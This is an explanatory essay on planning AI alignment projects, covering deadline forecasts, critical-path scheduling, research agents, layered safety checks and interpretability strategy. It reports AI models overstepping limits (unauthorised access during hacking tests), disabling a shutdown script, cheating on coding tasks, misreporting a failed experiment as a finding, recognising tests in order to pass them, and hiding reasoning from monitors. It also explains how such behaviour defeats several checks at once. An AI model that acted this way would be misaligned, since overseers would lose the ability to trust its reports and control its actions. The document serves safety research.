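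Forecasters' past accuracy is some guide to whom to believe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to eighteen. Applying the same adjustment to Hassabis's forecast would give a range of two to nine years, although a rule based on six-month predictions may not work for longer ones.

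Forecasts can also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. A team that estimates its hazard only at the start of a three-year plan will probably be using an outdated number for most of it.

### Which deadlines to plan for

Planning for the most likely deadline may not help, because the plan may be unable to do anything about it. In the example, saving a year helps only if the deadline falls in the third year (a 12% chance), when the faster plan would be in time and the original would be late. Raising the success probability helps only if the deadline falls after the third year (a 55% chance). In the remaining 33% of cases, the deadline arrives within two years and neither change helps, so a manager who is sure that the deadline is eighteen months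 away needs a different plan.

*When you plan according to your AI timelines* (Ladish, 2023) proposes giving more weight to futures in which alignment succeeds. Ladish put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 70% and assumed that AGI without alignment would mean human extinction. Ladish expected that in more than 80% of the futures that go well, people would have gained over five extra years, either by agreeing to delay AGI or by using a limited AI system to help delay it. Ladish therefore planned around a date about 30 years away. The extra time would exist mostly because people had worked to get it, so the later date was no reason to relax.

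In a reply to Ladish, Jackson Wagner argues for focusing on futures in which humanity narrowly succeeds or narrowly fails. Alignment work matters most in these futures, just as a vote matters most in a close election. It achieves little in a future that is doomed or would have gone well anyway.

The two approaches can give opposite answers. Suppose an early deadline and a late one are equally likely, and that without the team's work, alignment succeeds 5% of the time if the deadline is early and 45% of the time if it is late. Nine out of ten successes happen with the late deadline, so Ladish's approach would favour planning for it. But suppose the team's work would add three percentage points if the deadline is early and only one if it is late, perhaps because many other people would have joined the field by then. The team would do three times as much good with the early deadline, even though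 success would still be much less likely.

A deadline's weight should be proportional to its probability times the marginal effect, which is how much the team's work would change the chance of success. The late deadline gets 0.5 × 1 and the early one 0.5 × 3, so their weights are 25% and 75%. If the early deadline had a probability of only 10%, the products would be 0.9 for the late deadline and 0.3 for the early one, and the weights would be reversed.

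A team can use these weights to judge a change that is good for one deadline and bad for the other. For example, suppose dropping a long training programme for new researchers would increase the team's effect by 20% if the deadline is early and reduce it by 40% if it is late. The expected gain is 0.75 × 20% − 0.25 × 40% = 5%, so the team should drop the programme.

The team can't decide how to divide its budget from the weights alone. If every extra dollar did as much good as the last, the team should spend everything on preparing for the early deadline. In practice the best projects run out, and the team should move money to preparing for the late deadline once the next dollar would do more good there. Mowshowitz asks for a plan that can cope with both cases, and rejects both plans that need more time than 2027 would allow and plans that fail if nothing decisive happens that year.

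There are several arguments for concentrating on early deadlines. If the deadline is near, few people will have time to work on alignment, so each person's work matters more. The risk of AI takeover is probably also higher, so there is more of it to reduce. People who already work with the leading AI companies can influence the systems that matter if the deadline is early, but in ten years other companies or governments may be in charge. And if the deadline turns out to be late, the team can often still prepare for it then, whereas it can't go back and prepare for an early deadline it has missed.

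Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts much of this but argues that people overlook the advantages of a later date. The note, which its authors call rough, compares futures in which AI fully automates its own research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. With more time, researchers can learn more about the problem and the field can grow. If the community's resources grew by 10% to 25% a year, as they have in the past, they would be two to six times as large after eight years. Some work, such as building an AI safety community in China, also takes too long to leave until the end.

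Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. Two of its researchers separately estimated how good that future would be for each date. Both rated 2035 highest, about 30% to 50% above 2027. On the 2027 timeline, one company or government is more likely to seize extreme power, and society has less time to prepare. On the 2045 timeline, authoritarian countries are likely to have more influence. The researchers admit that they could have rated 2027 highest with a slightly different model or on another day.

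To include this, the team multiplies each deadline's weight by the value of success. If success with the late deadline is worth 1.5 times as much, the example's weights become 67% for the early deadline and 33% for the late one. The early deadline still comes first because the team's work has three times the effect there. Forethought's argument puts the late deadline first only when the effects differ by a smaller factor than the values do, for example if the team would add 1.2 points with the early deadline and 1 with the late one.

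Forethought therefore gives different people different advice. Experienced researchers who can start at once probably do the most to prevent a takeover if the date is early. Funders should focus more on 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and slower progress might let them pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research and that people can still control. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should tentatively focus on 2045, because Forethought thinks humanity is more likely to avoid an AI takeover if the date is that late.

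Forethought published this advice in January 2026 and deliberately left out how likely each date was, so the November forecasts affect how to apply it. Suppose a funder had given 2035 one and a half times the weight of 2027. If 2027 now seems twice as likely relative to 2035 as it did before, it should get a third more weight than 2035.

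## Check whether an intervention shortens the whole plan

Saving six months on one task may not make the whole plan finish any earlier, because some tasks run in parallel. Before comparing the processors with the audit, the manager therefore has to find out how much earlier the whole plan would finish.

### The critical path

Suppose the example plan has five tasks. Researchers spend 10 months building a test for hidden goals in a language model, then 14 months using it to find a training method that removes those goals. Meanwhile, engineers spend 18 months building the computing setup for very large training runs. When both are ready, the team spends 7 months confirming that the method works on large models and 5 months building it into the training of a real system.

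The critical path is the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order. Here it runs from the test to the method, the confirmation and the handover, and its length of 10 + 14 + 7 + 5 = 36 months sets the plan's completion time. The chain that starts with the computing setup takes 30 months, so the setup has six months of slack, meaning it could finish six months late without delaying the plan.

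If the manager hires more engineers and they finish the setup in 9 months instead of 18, the plan still takes three years, because the team has no method to confirm until month 24. Speeding up the search for a method does shorten the plan, but only up to a point. If the search takes 6 months instead of 14, the method is ready in month 16, but the team has to wait until month 18 for the setup, so the plan gets six months shorter, not eight.

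Slack can also allow quality improvements that don't delay the plan. A three-month audit of the whole plan had to raise the probability of success by 2.1 percentage points to make up for the delay, but a three-month audit of just the computing setup delays nothing, so it only has to be worth the money spent on it.

James Kelley and Morgan Walker developed this method in the 1950s while working on construction schedules for the chemical company DuPont. In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959), they gave each task a normal duration and a "crash" duration, the shortest possible with extra spending, and a cost for each. Project crashing means shortening tasks on the critical path where saving time costs least, and checking after each reduction whether another chain of tasks has become the longest.

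Suppose the example plan has these costs:

| Task | Normal length | Shortest length | Cost of saving a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the test | 10 months | 8 months | $2 million |
| Find the training method | 14 months | 6 months | $5 million |
| Build the computing setup | 18 months | 12 months | $1 million |
| Confirm the method | 7 months | 4 months | $3 million |
| Hand it over | 5 months | 4 months | $4 million |

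The computing setup is the cheapest step to shorten, but shortening it doesn't make the plan faster at first, because the search for a method and the test together take longer. The manager should first cut two months from the test, then three from the confirmation and one from the handover, which shortens the plan by six months for $17 million. The search is the next cheapest step to shorten. Once the manager has cut four months from it, the search and the test together take 18 months, the same as the setup. After that, each month saved costs $6 million, because the manager has to shorten both the search and the setup.

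With these prices, the manager can compare time with quality in dollars. With no fallback, saving a month raises the example plan's chance of winning by about 0.4 percentage points. This works out to 0.18 points per million dollars spent on speeding up the test and 0.13 on the confirmation. A $10 million audit that raised the success probability by three points without delaying anything would add about 1.7 points to the chance of winning, or 0.17 per million. The manager should pay first to save the two months on the test, then for the audit, and then to save the months on the confirmation.

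### Does alignment need decades of serial work?

Spending more money doesn't always make a plan faster. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, illustrated this with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four 25-year chunks. Each step in a chunk depends on the one before, so a chunk takes at least 25 years no matter how many people work on it.

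The four serial chunks can run side by side, so the research takes 25 years however many people join. The parallel work has 20 years of slack. Speeding up just one of the serial chunks doesn't shorten the plan either, because the other three still take 25 years each.

If the deadline is 26 years away, the research finishes with a year to spare. If the deadline moves two years closer, the research finishes a year late, even if all 900 person-years of parallel work are already done. Soares used the model to warn against alignment research that also speeds up AI capabilities.

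A deadline 26 years away is late compared with recent forecasts. At the example's hazard of 0.20 a year, the chance of having at least 25 years before the deadline is 0.7%. Anyone who accepts both the model and the hazard should conclude that this plan will almost certainly be late and look for a way to postpone the deadline.

Soares believes some alignment work must be done in sequence, based on the history of mathematics and physics. He doubts a larger team could have replaced the years of concentrated thought that Einstein put into general relativity and Grothendieck put into rebuilding algebraic geometry. Fields also tend to build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained on the old ideas, finds better ones. If alignment needs three of these generational changes, five years won't be enough, no matter how many people join.

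Soares also argues that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large doesn't finish in a quarter of the time. A talented newcomer usually starts a new line of research instead of speeding up an existing one. Soares sees no synergy between the programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, for example. He thinks assistants and operational support could make a leading researcher perhaps twice as fast. If every line of research takes 30 years, adding a tenth line doesn't bring the answer any closer. In practice, though, some lines will be shorter than others, and more attempts make it more likely that one of them is short.

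Critics reply that these examples come from theory, which is unusually serial, and that engineering can absorb far more people, as wartime technology programmes did. Defenders of the model answer that engineers need a well-specified problem, and that nobody yet knows what solving alignment would involve, even in principle. Soares accepts that some alignment work is easy to divide among people, especially work similar to observing how current models behave. Much of the work at AI companies is of this kind.

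Parallel work may also help researchers choose the right serial work. A few hundred quick experiments might show a theorist in the first year that a concept is wrong, before they spend 25 years on it. The toy model leaves out this benefit because its researchers already know which four chunks they need.

The most important reply in 2026 is that humans may not have to do the serial work themselves. They might only need to align an AI system well enough to trust it with the research, and it could then work through decades' worth of problems in much less time. But the developers would have to judge whether the system was doing honest, competent work on questions whose answers they couldn't check. If that judgement requires the missing theory, humans have to do the serial work before the handover, so the handover saves no time.

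Neither side can cite a completed alignment project, so the argument depends on which other fields one thinks alignment resembles. The three-year example plan treats alignment mostly as engineering. Someone who agrees with Soares should lower the plan's probability of success rather than simply change its length from 3 years to 25. The team could still finish its five tasks in three years, but the result probably wouldn't work. If the probability of success is very low, shortening the schedule does little good.

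### How much time AI research agents save

Agents can shorten serial work by carrying out each step faster, which extra staff cannot do. Suppose 1.8 of the example plan's 3 years go to writing code, running small experiments and analysing data, and agents do all of this ten times as fast. That part now takes 0.18 years. The other 1.2 years, spent on things like waiting for large training runs and interpreting results, stay the same, so the whole plan takes 1.38 years.

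A tenfold speed-up of 60% of the work makes the whole plan only 2.2 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even infinitely fast agents would leave 1.2 years of work, so making the agents ten times faster again would save only another two months, while doubling the speed of the other 40% of the work would save seven months.

The first tenfold speed-up still raises the chance of winning from 22.0% to 30.4% if the success probability stays at 40%. The agents might make mistakes that people miss, which would lower the success probability, but the faster plan would be worse than the original only if that probability fell below 29%.

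Checking the work also takes less time with the agents. Repeating six months of experiments would normally have to add 4.2 points to the success probability to justify the delay. With agents that work ten times as fast, the repetition takes 18 days and has to add only 0.4 points. A team that uses some of the time it saves for checks could make its plan both faster and more likely to work.

A tenfold speed-up is realistic for some safety tasks. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of its completed and discontinued safety goals, describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. On 8 questions and 3 generations of safeguards, the system beat the best entry from outside experts competing for rewards in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had run for weeks or months. This may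 be partly because jailbreaks are easy to check, since a prompt either gets past the safeguard or doesn't.

Choosing which experiments to run is harder to automate, but agents have improved at it quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each participant described experiments to a separate AI coding agent, which ran them on a single processor and reported the results. The study measured skill by how much processor time a participant needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about $280 per attempt, compared with $9,100 for a human expert.

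This result applies directly to serial time, because each participant could run only one experiment at a time. A factor of 2.3 means the same score takes less than half the time on the same hardware. If the example plan's 1.8 years consisted entirely of such experiments, this speedup would shorten the whole plan from 3 years to about 2. The saving may grow, since the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

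But the problems came with a quick and reliable score, which alignment researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. If Opus 5.5's advantage also halved, the example plan would still take about 2.8 years. The models were also worse than the strongest experts at telling a real improvement from random variation, and they never had a fundamentally new idea. The human experts' final entries didn't contain one either, so this is weak evidence that models are less inventive than people.

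In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the everyday work of their research group, Epoch AI. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. An alignment team that missed such a mistake would save time but draw the wrong conclusion.

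A model that scores 65% doesn't cut working time by 65%, because someone still has to find and fix the errors in the rest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees in a second round of tests in November. When a model does reach that standard on a task, the time savings can come suddenly. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step.

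Scientists in other fields report smaller savings so far. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that amounts to working about 1.2 times as fast. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as you would expect if AI helps them produce ideas faster than they can test them.

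Checking takes time too. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT and found that the scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests.

In the example alignment plan, the bottleneck would probably be the large training runs and the people who interpret them, rather than the growth of cell cultures. If agents propose fifty training methods and the team has enough processors to confirm only two, the extra ideas save no time. They can still make the plan more likely to work, without changing its completion time, if the team picks a better method from the fifty than it would have found on its own.

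### Why schedules are too short

Even a careful task network usually gives too early a finishing date, partly because a plan has to wait for the slowest of the tasks that run side by side. Suppose a plan has two such tasks, and each is equally likely to take one year or three. Each takes two years on average, but the chance that both take one year is only one in four. Otherwise the plan takes three years, so its average is 2.5 years.

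The error grows with the number of tasks. With five such tasks, the plan takes 2.9 years on average. The error shrinks if the tasks tend to run late together, for instance because they depend on the same processors. If the two original tasks are always fast or slow together, the plan takes two years on average.

A task with slack can also delay a plan if its duration is uncertain. In the five-task network, the computing setup took 18 months and the team needed it by month 24. If the setup is equally likely to take 10 months or 26, it still takes 18 on average, but half the time it delays the plan by two months. Making it more predictable would save a month on average, even though it isn't on the critical path when every task takes its average time. The manager should therefore look at how often each task is critical across the range of possible schedules.

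The other reason is optimism. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of 49 days, which was still too short.

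If alignment teams underestimate by the same factor, the three-year plan takes 4.9 years, and its chance of winning is 15% instead of 22%. With a constant hazard, the gain in success probability needed to justify an extra year stays the same. But if the team also underestimates how long its improvements take, a "three-month" audit would take nearly five months, and its break-even gain would rise from 2.1 percentage points to 3.4. So the team should be as sceptical about the length of an audit as about the rest of the schedule.

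Looking at similar past projects can reduce the bias. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) describes a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum and estimated it would need 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. Despite knowing this, the expert had given an estimate in the same range as everyone else. The team finished after eight years.

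Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this approach into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The planner chooses a group of similar past projects, finds out how far each overran, and uses that distribution to adjust the new estimate. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that adding 40% to the budget of a British rail project leaves an even chance of overspending, and adding 57% reduces the chance to one in five.

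An alignment team should average its chance of winning over the whole range of possible completion times. If half of similar projects finish on schedule and half take twice as long, the example plan takes either three years or six, and its chance of winning is 17%. If 40% of similar projects never finish and the rest are on time, the chance is 13%. In the second case, the team might do better to reduce the risk of abandoning the project than to speed it up, because cutting that risk from 40% to 30% would add 2.2 points to its chance of winning, more than saving six months would.

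### A record of safety goals

The difficulty is finding similar projects, because few AI developers publish dated safety goals and then report what became of them. Anthropic has done so since February 2026 in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a detailed list of non-binding goals. For some goals, the company also stated how confident it was of success. These are the ones it had completed or dropped by the end of October:

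| Goal | Stated confidence | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report on data retention | High | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | High | 1 April 2026 | Reported complete on 2 April |
| Study the cost of extreme security practices | None given | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then broadly met |
| Publish policy proposals | None given | 1 July 2026 | Reported complete on 8 July |
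| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | None given | 30 September 2026 | Met on time |
| Train and assess Claude in line with its constitution | Moderate to high | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |
| Automate the search for jailbreaks | Moderate | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

This is a better record than the planning fallacy would suggest. Anthropic met or came within about a week of five of its seven targets. It finished the jailbreak project almost three months early, despite having described it as a research problem with unpredictable progress. Some of the other goals were easy to schedule, though, since they involved writing a report or choosing projects. Anthropic also set the goals itself and judged whether it had met them.

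The security study ran four and a half months past its first target because Anthropic moved the people and resources to another security goal that it considered more valuable. That may have been the right decision, and the delay didn't come from misestimating the work. A reference class should still include such delays, because an alignment team can also lose its staff to a more urgent project.

The goal closest to an alignment plan had the least clear outcome. Anthropic planned to check samples of its training data against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. It also planned to test its alignment assessments thoroughly with deliberately misaligned models. According to Anthropic, it did less of this testing than it had intended. It stopped running the data check routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The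 company has since retired the goal while it considers which alignment goals would be most effective. This is little help in estimating how long a three-year alignment plan will really take, because the record contains no finished alignment project of that size.

The remaining goals leave little room for delay. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its AI systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. It aims to have comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development by 1 January 2027 and a broad set of security improvements by 1 July. If the monitoring is delayed as long as the security study was, it will be ready in mid-May.

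## Check whether an intervention raises the chance of success

An audit can show that a training method fails and still leave the method no better. Before paying for an audit, the manager has to ask what the team would do with the findings.

### Improving the result or learning about it

Some interventions make a method more likely to work, such as correcting a badly designed reward in training. Others, such as audits and longer trials, only reveal whether the method works.

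Suppose the audit takes three months and catches 70% of faulty methods. The example plan has a 60% chance of producing a faulty method, so the auditors find a fault 42% of the time. If the team can repair half of the faults they find, the success probability rises by 21 points, to 61%. If it can't repair any, the success probability stays at 40% and the audit only delays the plan. With no fallback, that delay lowers the chance of winning from 22.0% to 20.9%.

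The audit does give the team a reason to trust a method that passes. Out of 100 such plans, 40 produce a sound method and 18 produce a faulty one that the auditors miss, so a method that passes has a 69% chance of working. Using 69% as the new success probability in the formula would be a mistake, because it ignores the 42 plans whose methods the auditors rejected.

Knowing about a fault can still help if there is a fallback. Suppose the fallback has a 20% chance of working, and deploying a faulty method would rule out the fallback. A team that finds a fault and withholds the method keeps that 20% chance. Even without repairs, the audit raises the chance of a good outcome from 31.0% to 34.8%.

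False alarms reduce these gains. If the auditors also rejected one sound method in ten and the team threw those methods away, the probability of success would drop by four percentage points.

Developers don't always manage to fix the problems they find. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, or taken other unauthorised actions on the internet, during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in the documents it publishes with its models, but its later models still had them.

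### The arithmetic of layered checks

No single check catches every fault, so developers use several. Suppose each check misses 30% of faults. If two checks are independent, meaning that a fault that gets past one is no more likely to get past the other, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Six independent checks miss 0.3^6, or 0.07%, about one fault in 1,400.

Now suppose that 5% of faults have some property that defeats all six checks, which is called a common-cause failure. If each check still catches 70% of the other faults, the six together miss 5% + 0.95 × 0.07%, or about 5.1%. That is about 70 times as many as before, although each check's own catch rate falls only from 70% to 66.5%.

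A seventh check of the same kind lowers the miss rate only from 5.07% to 5.02%. A different kind of check that catches 70% of all faults, including 70% of those the other six miss, lowers it to 1.5%. That is about 73 times the reduction, so the different check would be the better choice even at fifty times the price.

A different kind of check can be worth adding even if it is much weaker. The table shows how good it has to be to beat one more check of the same kind:

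| Checks already in place | Missed if all are independent | Missed with a 5% common cause | Catch rate a different kind of check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33.5% | 60% |
| 2 | 9% | 13.6% | 44% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 5.2% | 3% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 5.1% | 1% |

With one check in place, adding another good one of the same kind makes sense unless a different kind of check is nearly as good. Once there are six of the same kind, a different check is better even if it catches only one fault in fifty.

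The answer for the seventh check hardly depends on the 5% figure. If common-cause failures affect more than about 0.1% of faults, a different check that catches only 30% of faults helps more than a seventh similar one. Few teams could show that their own rate is lower.

To estimate how many faulty models would get past all its checks, a team has to try every check on the same models, because testing each check separately doesn't show whether they miss the same ones. The team could build models with known faults and count how many go undetected. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% do, it would need to test about 60 different faulty models and catch every one. Even then, faults that researchers plant may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

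### What defeats several checks at once

The best-documented common cause is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass, so more tests of the same kind would have given the same result.

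Anthropic's researchers found the problem by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They subtracted a pattern that corresponded to recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The subtraction itself could have caused some of the misbehaviour, but the DeepMind team doubts it did.

Checks that rely on a model's written reasoning also all fail if the model does its thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A developer with three monitors that all rely on written reasoning should therefore count them as little more than one.

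A model might also misbehave only when its input contains evidence that no tester can fake, such as the prime factors of a number too large for the testers to factor. No behavioural test could trigger this fault, however many the team ran.

A tool that looks inside the model is less likely to fail for the same reasons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use one language model to describe another's activations in words, and a third to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The descriptions can include thoughts the model didn't have,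 so the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

A common cause can weaken separate arguments, just as it can weaken separate tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments for its claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, including Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessment of current ones. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. If it is, both of those arguments could be weaker than they look.

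### A plan that relies on checks

*Putting up Bumpers*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, argues for a plan that is ready sooner even though it gives less certainty. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman thinks developers probably won't understand alignment well enough in time to know in advance that a training method will work. He argues that they should become very good at noticing when it hasn't worked, and then try again.

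The plan covers early AGI that is roughly as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. Developers would use it to automate alignment research. The plan's main premise is that if such a system is misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known technique can reveal this in time. Bowman also assumes that ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned model, that existing methods can produce an aligned one under good conditions, and that theory won't soon be able to predict which one a developer will get.

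The developer starts with a pretrained model and trains it to be helpful, honest and harmless. At several points during training, researchers audit it with many methods, such as examining its activations and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they see a warning sign, they look for the approximate cause, for example by reading training logs or comparing earlier versions of the model. They then go back to the version before the problem arose, change the training and try again.

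The loop ends when the warning signs stop. The developer then deploys the model but keeps monitoring it, and searches for causes again if a new warning sign appears. If the model keeps failing in the same way, the developer changes plans and explains publicly why alignment looks so difficult.

Bowman doesn't consider any single check reliable enough, but he expects that about half a dozen, each built to a high standard, would catch every dangerous form of misalignment in an early AGI. To evade them all, a model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its readable internal activity, and distinguish real opportunities from many artificial ones, without being much more intelligent than the people checking its work.

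This amounts to claiming that common-cause failures are very rare at that level of capability. Bowman proposes testing the claim with a red team of researchers who know every check and try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. Success would show that the checks need improvement, but failure would be less conclusive evidence of safety, because the team can build only a few of the many possible misaligned models.

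The essay acknowledges that whenever a team changes the training in response to an alarm, it favours models that don't set off the alarm, and some of these may merely be better at passing the checks. Bowman thinks a team with excellent and varied checks might repeat this loop thousands of times without much harm. But with two or three checks and bad luck, a handful of attempts could select a dangerous model that passes.

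Warning signs can also be ambiguous, since a test may not distinguish a mistake from a deliberate pattern. Each new attempt may mean discarding expensive training. So the plan doesn't guarantee an early finish, and it still needs competitors and regulators to leave the developer enough time. Bowman also expects the plan to stop working for systems far better than people at reasoning, because they might find ways past the checks that no human red team would think of. He hopes early AGI will be doing much of the safety research by then.

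Later events support the premise about detection better than the premise about repair. Behavioural tests failed on Sonnet 4.5, but a known technique exposed the problem, as Bowman had predicted. In the 2026 hacking incidents, however, the developer already knew about the faults and had not removed them. In Bowman's own early example, Anthropic found that unfinished versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, and adjusting the training reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

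### The case for understanding first

The alternative is to find out why a training method works before relying on it. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives two reasons in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). One is that you often can't tell from a model's behaviour what is going on inside it, especially if the model may be scheming. Gao compares behavioural testing to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. A programmer who can see the whole program as it runs may discover several wrong assumptions at once.

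The other reason is that AGI will probably be very different from current models. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works doesn't know when it will break again. Researchers who understand why an alignment method works are more likely to have one that keeps working, or at least to know in advance which changes would break it. Gao thinks many quicker methods will definitely fail at some point, and that their users are hoping the methods will last long enough.

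Understanding also protects against common causes that nobody has thought of. A red team can test only the evasions it can imagine, but a complete account of how a model works would in principle show any mechanism for evading checks.

Bowman accepts that deeper understanding would be better, but thinks it could take many years. Whether to wait for it depends largely on how well the checks work without it. At the example's deadline hazard of 0.20 a year, if the checks alone gave an 80% chance of success, a delay of more than about 13 months would lower the overall chance of success, even if understanding made success certain once the wait was over. If the checks gave only a 20% chance, waiting up to eight years for certainty could be worthwhile.

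### Two approaches to interpretability

Interpretability researchers, who study models' inner workings, face the same choice. The field's most ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer a whole model, somewhat as a programmer reconstructs source code from a compiled program. In 2025, Amodei wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful.

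By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on completely reverse-engineering models. It now chooses problems that it expects to matter for the safety of AGI and measures its progress on "proxy tasks", which are problems in today's models that resemble the ones it ultimately wants to solve. One such task is to find a hidden goal that other researchers have planted in a model. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed the team's Neel Nanda, summarised Nanda's view by saying that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

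The team considers the promise of its new approach the strongest argument for the change, but it was also disappointed by the progress of ambitious research, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a model's activations into simpler pieces, ideally one concept each. The pieces never added up to the original activations, and the team didn't know how small the error had to be for the tool to be useful. Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that detectors built on sparse autoencoders would handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders remained useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model.

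Simple methods often did better. The pattern that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat this method. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses this case to support its argument that useful work doesn't require a complete understanding of the model.

In another case, researchers investigated a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. This method is quick, but it depends on the model writing down its reasoning.

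Google DeepMind also lists technical obstacles to the ambitious goal. Models seem to represent many concepts with the same neurons, the small units that make up a network. When researchers switch off one component, others may take over its function, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Modern models also act over many steps and use outside tools, so researchers have much more to explain than a single answer. The team wants its research to be useful within about ten years and particularly values results that would matter if AGI arrives in two to five.

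Some critics think this way of choosing projects rules out the most important discoveries. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one of them points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Another participant replies that most progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects that too many would choose such work because they enjoy it.

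Gao disputes that ambitious work has stalled. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model performed one simple task, and their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, components that each contain 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and checked these explanations by disabling everything else in the network. The comparison is biased towards the newer work, though, because Gao's team trained its models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an ordinary one.

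Researchers are still far from understanding a network completely. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018, and says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. He grants that complete understanding might be impossible. One commenter on his essay thinks it is, because a capable model contains far more detail about the world than any person could take in.

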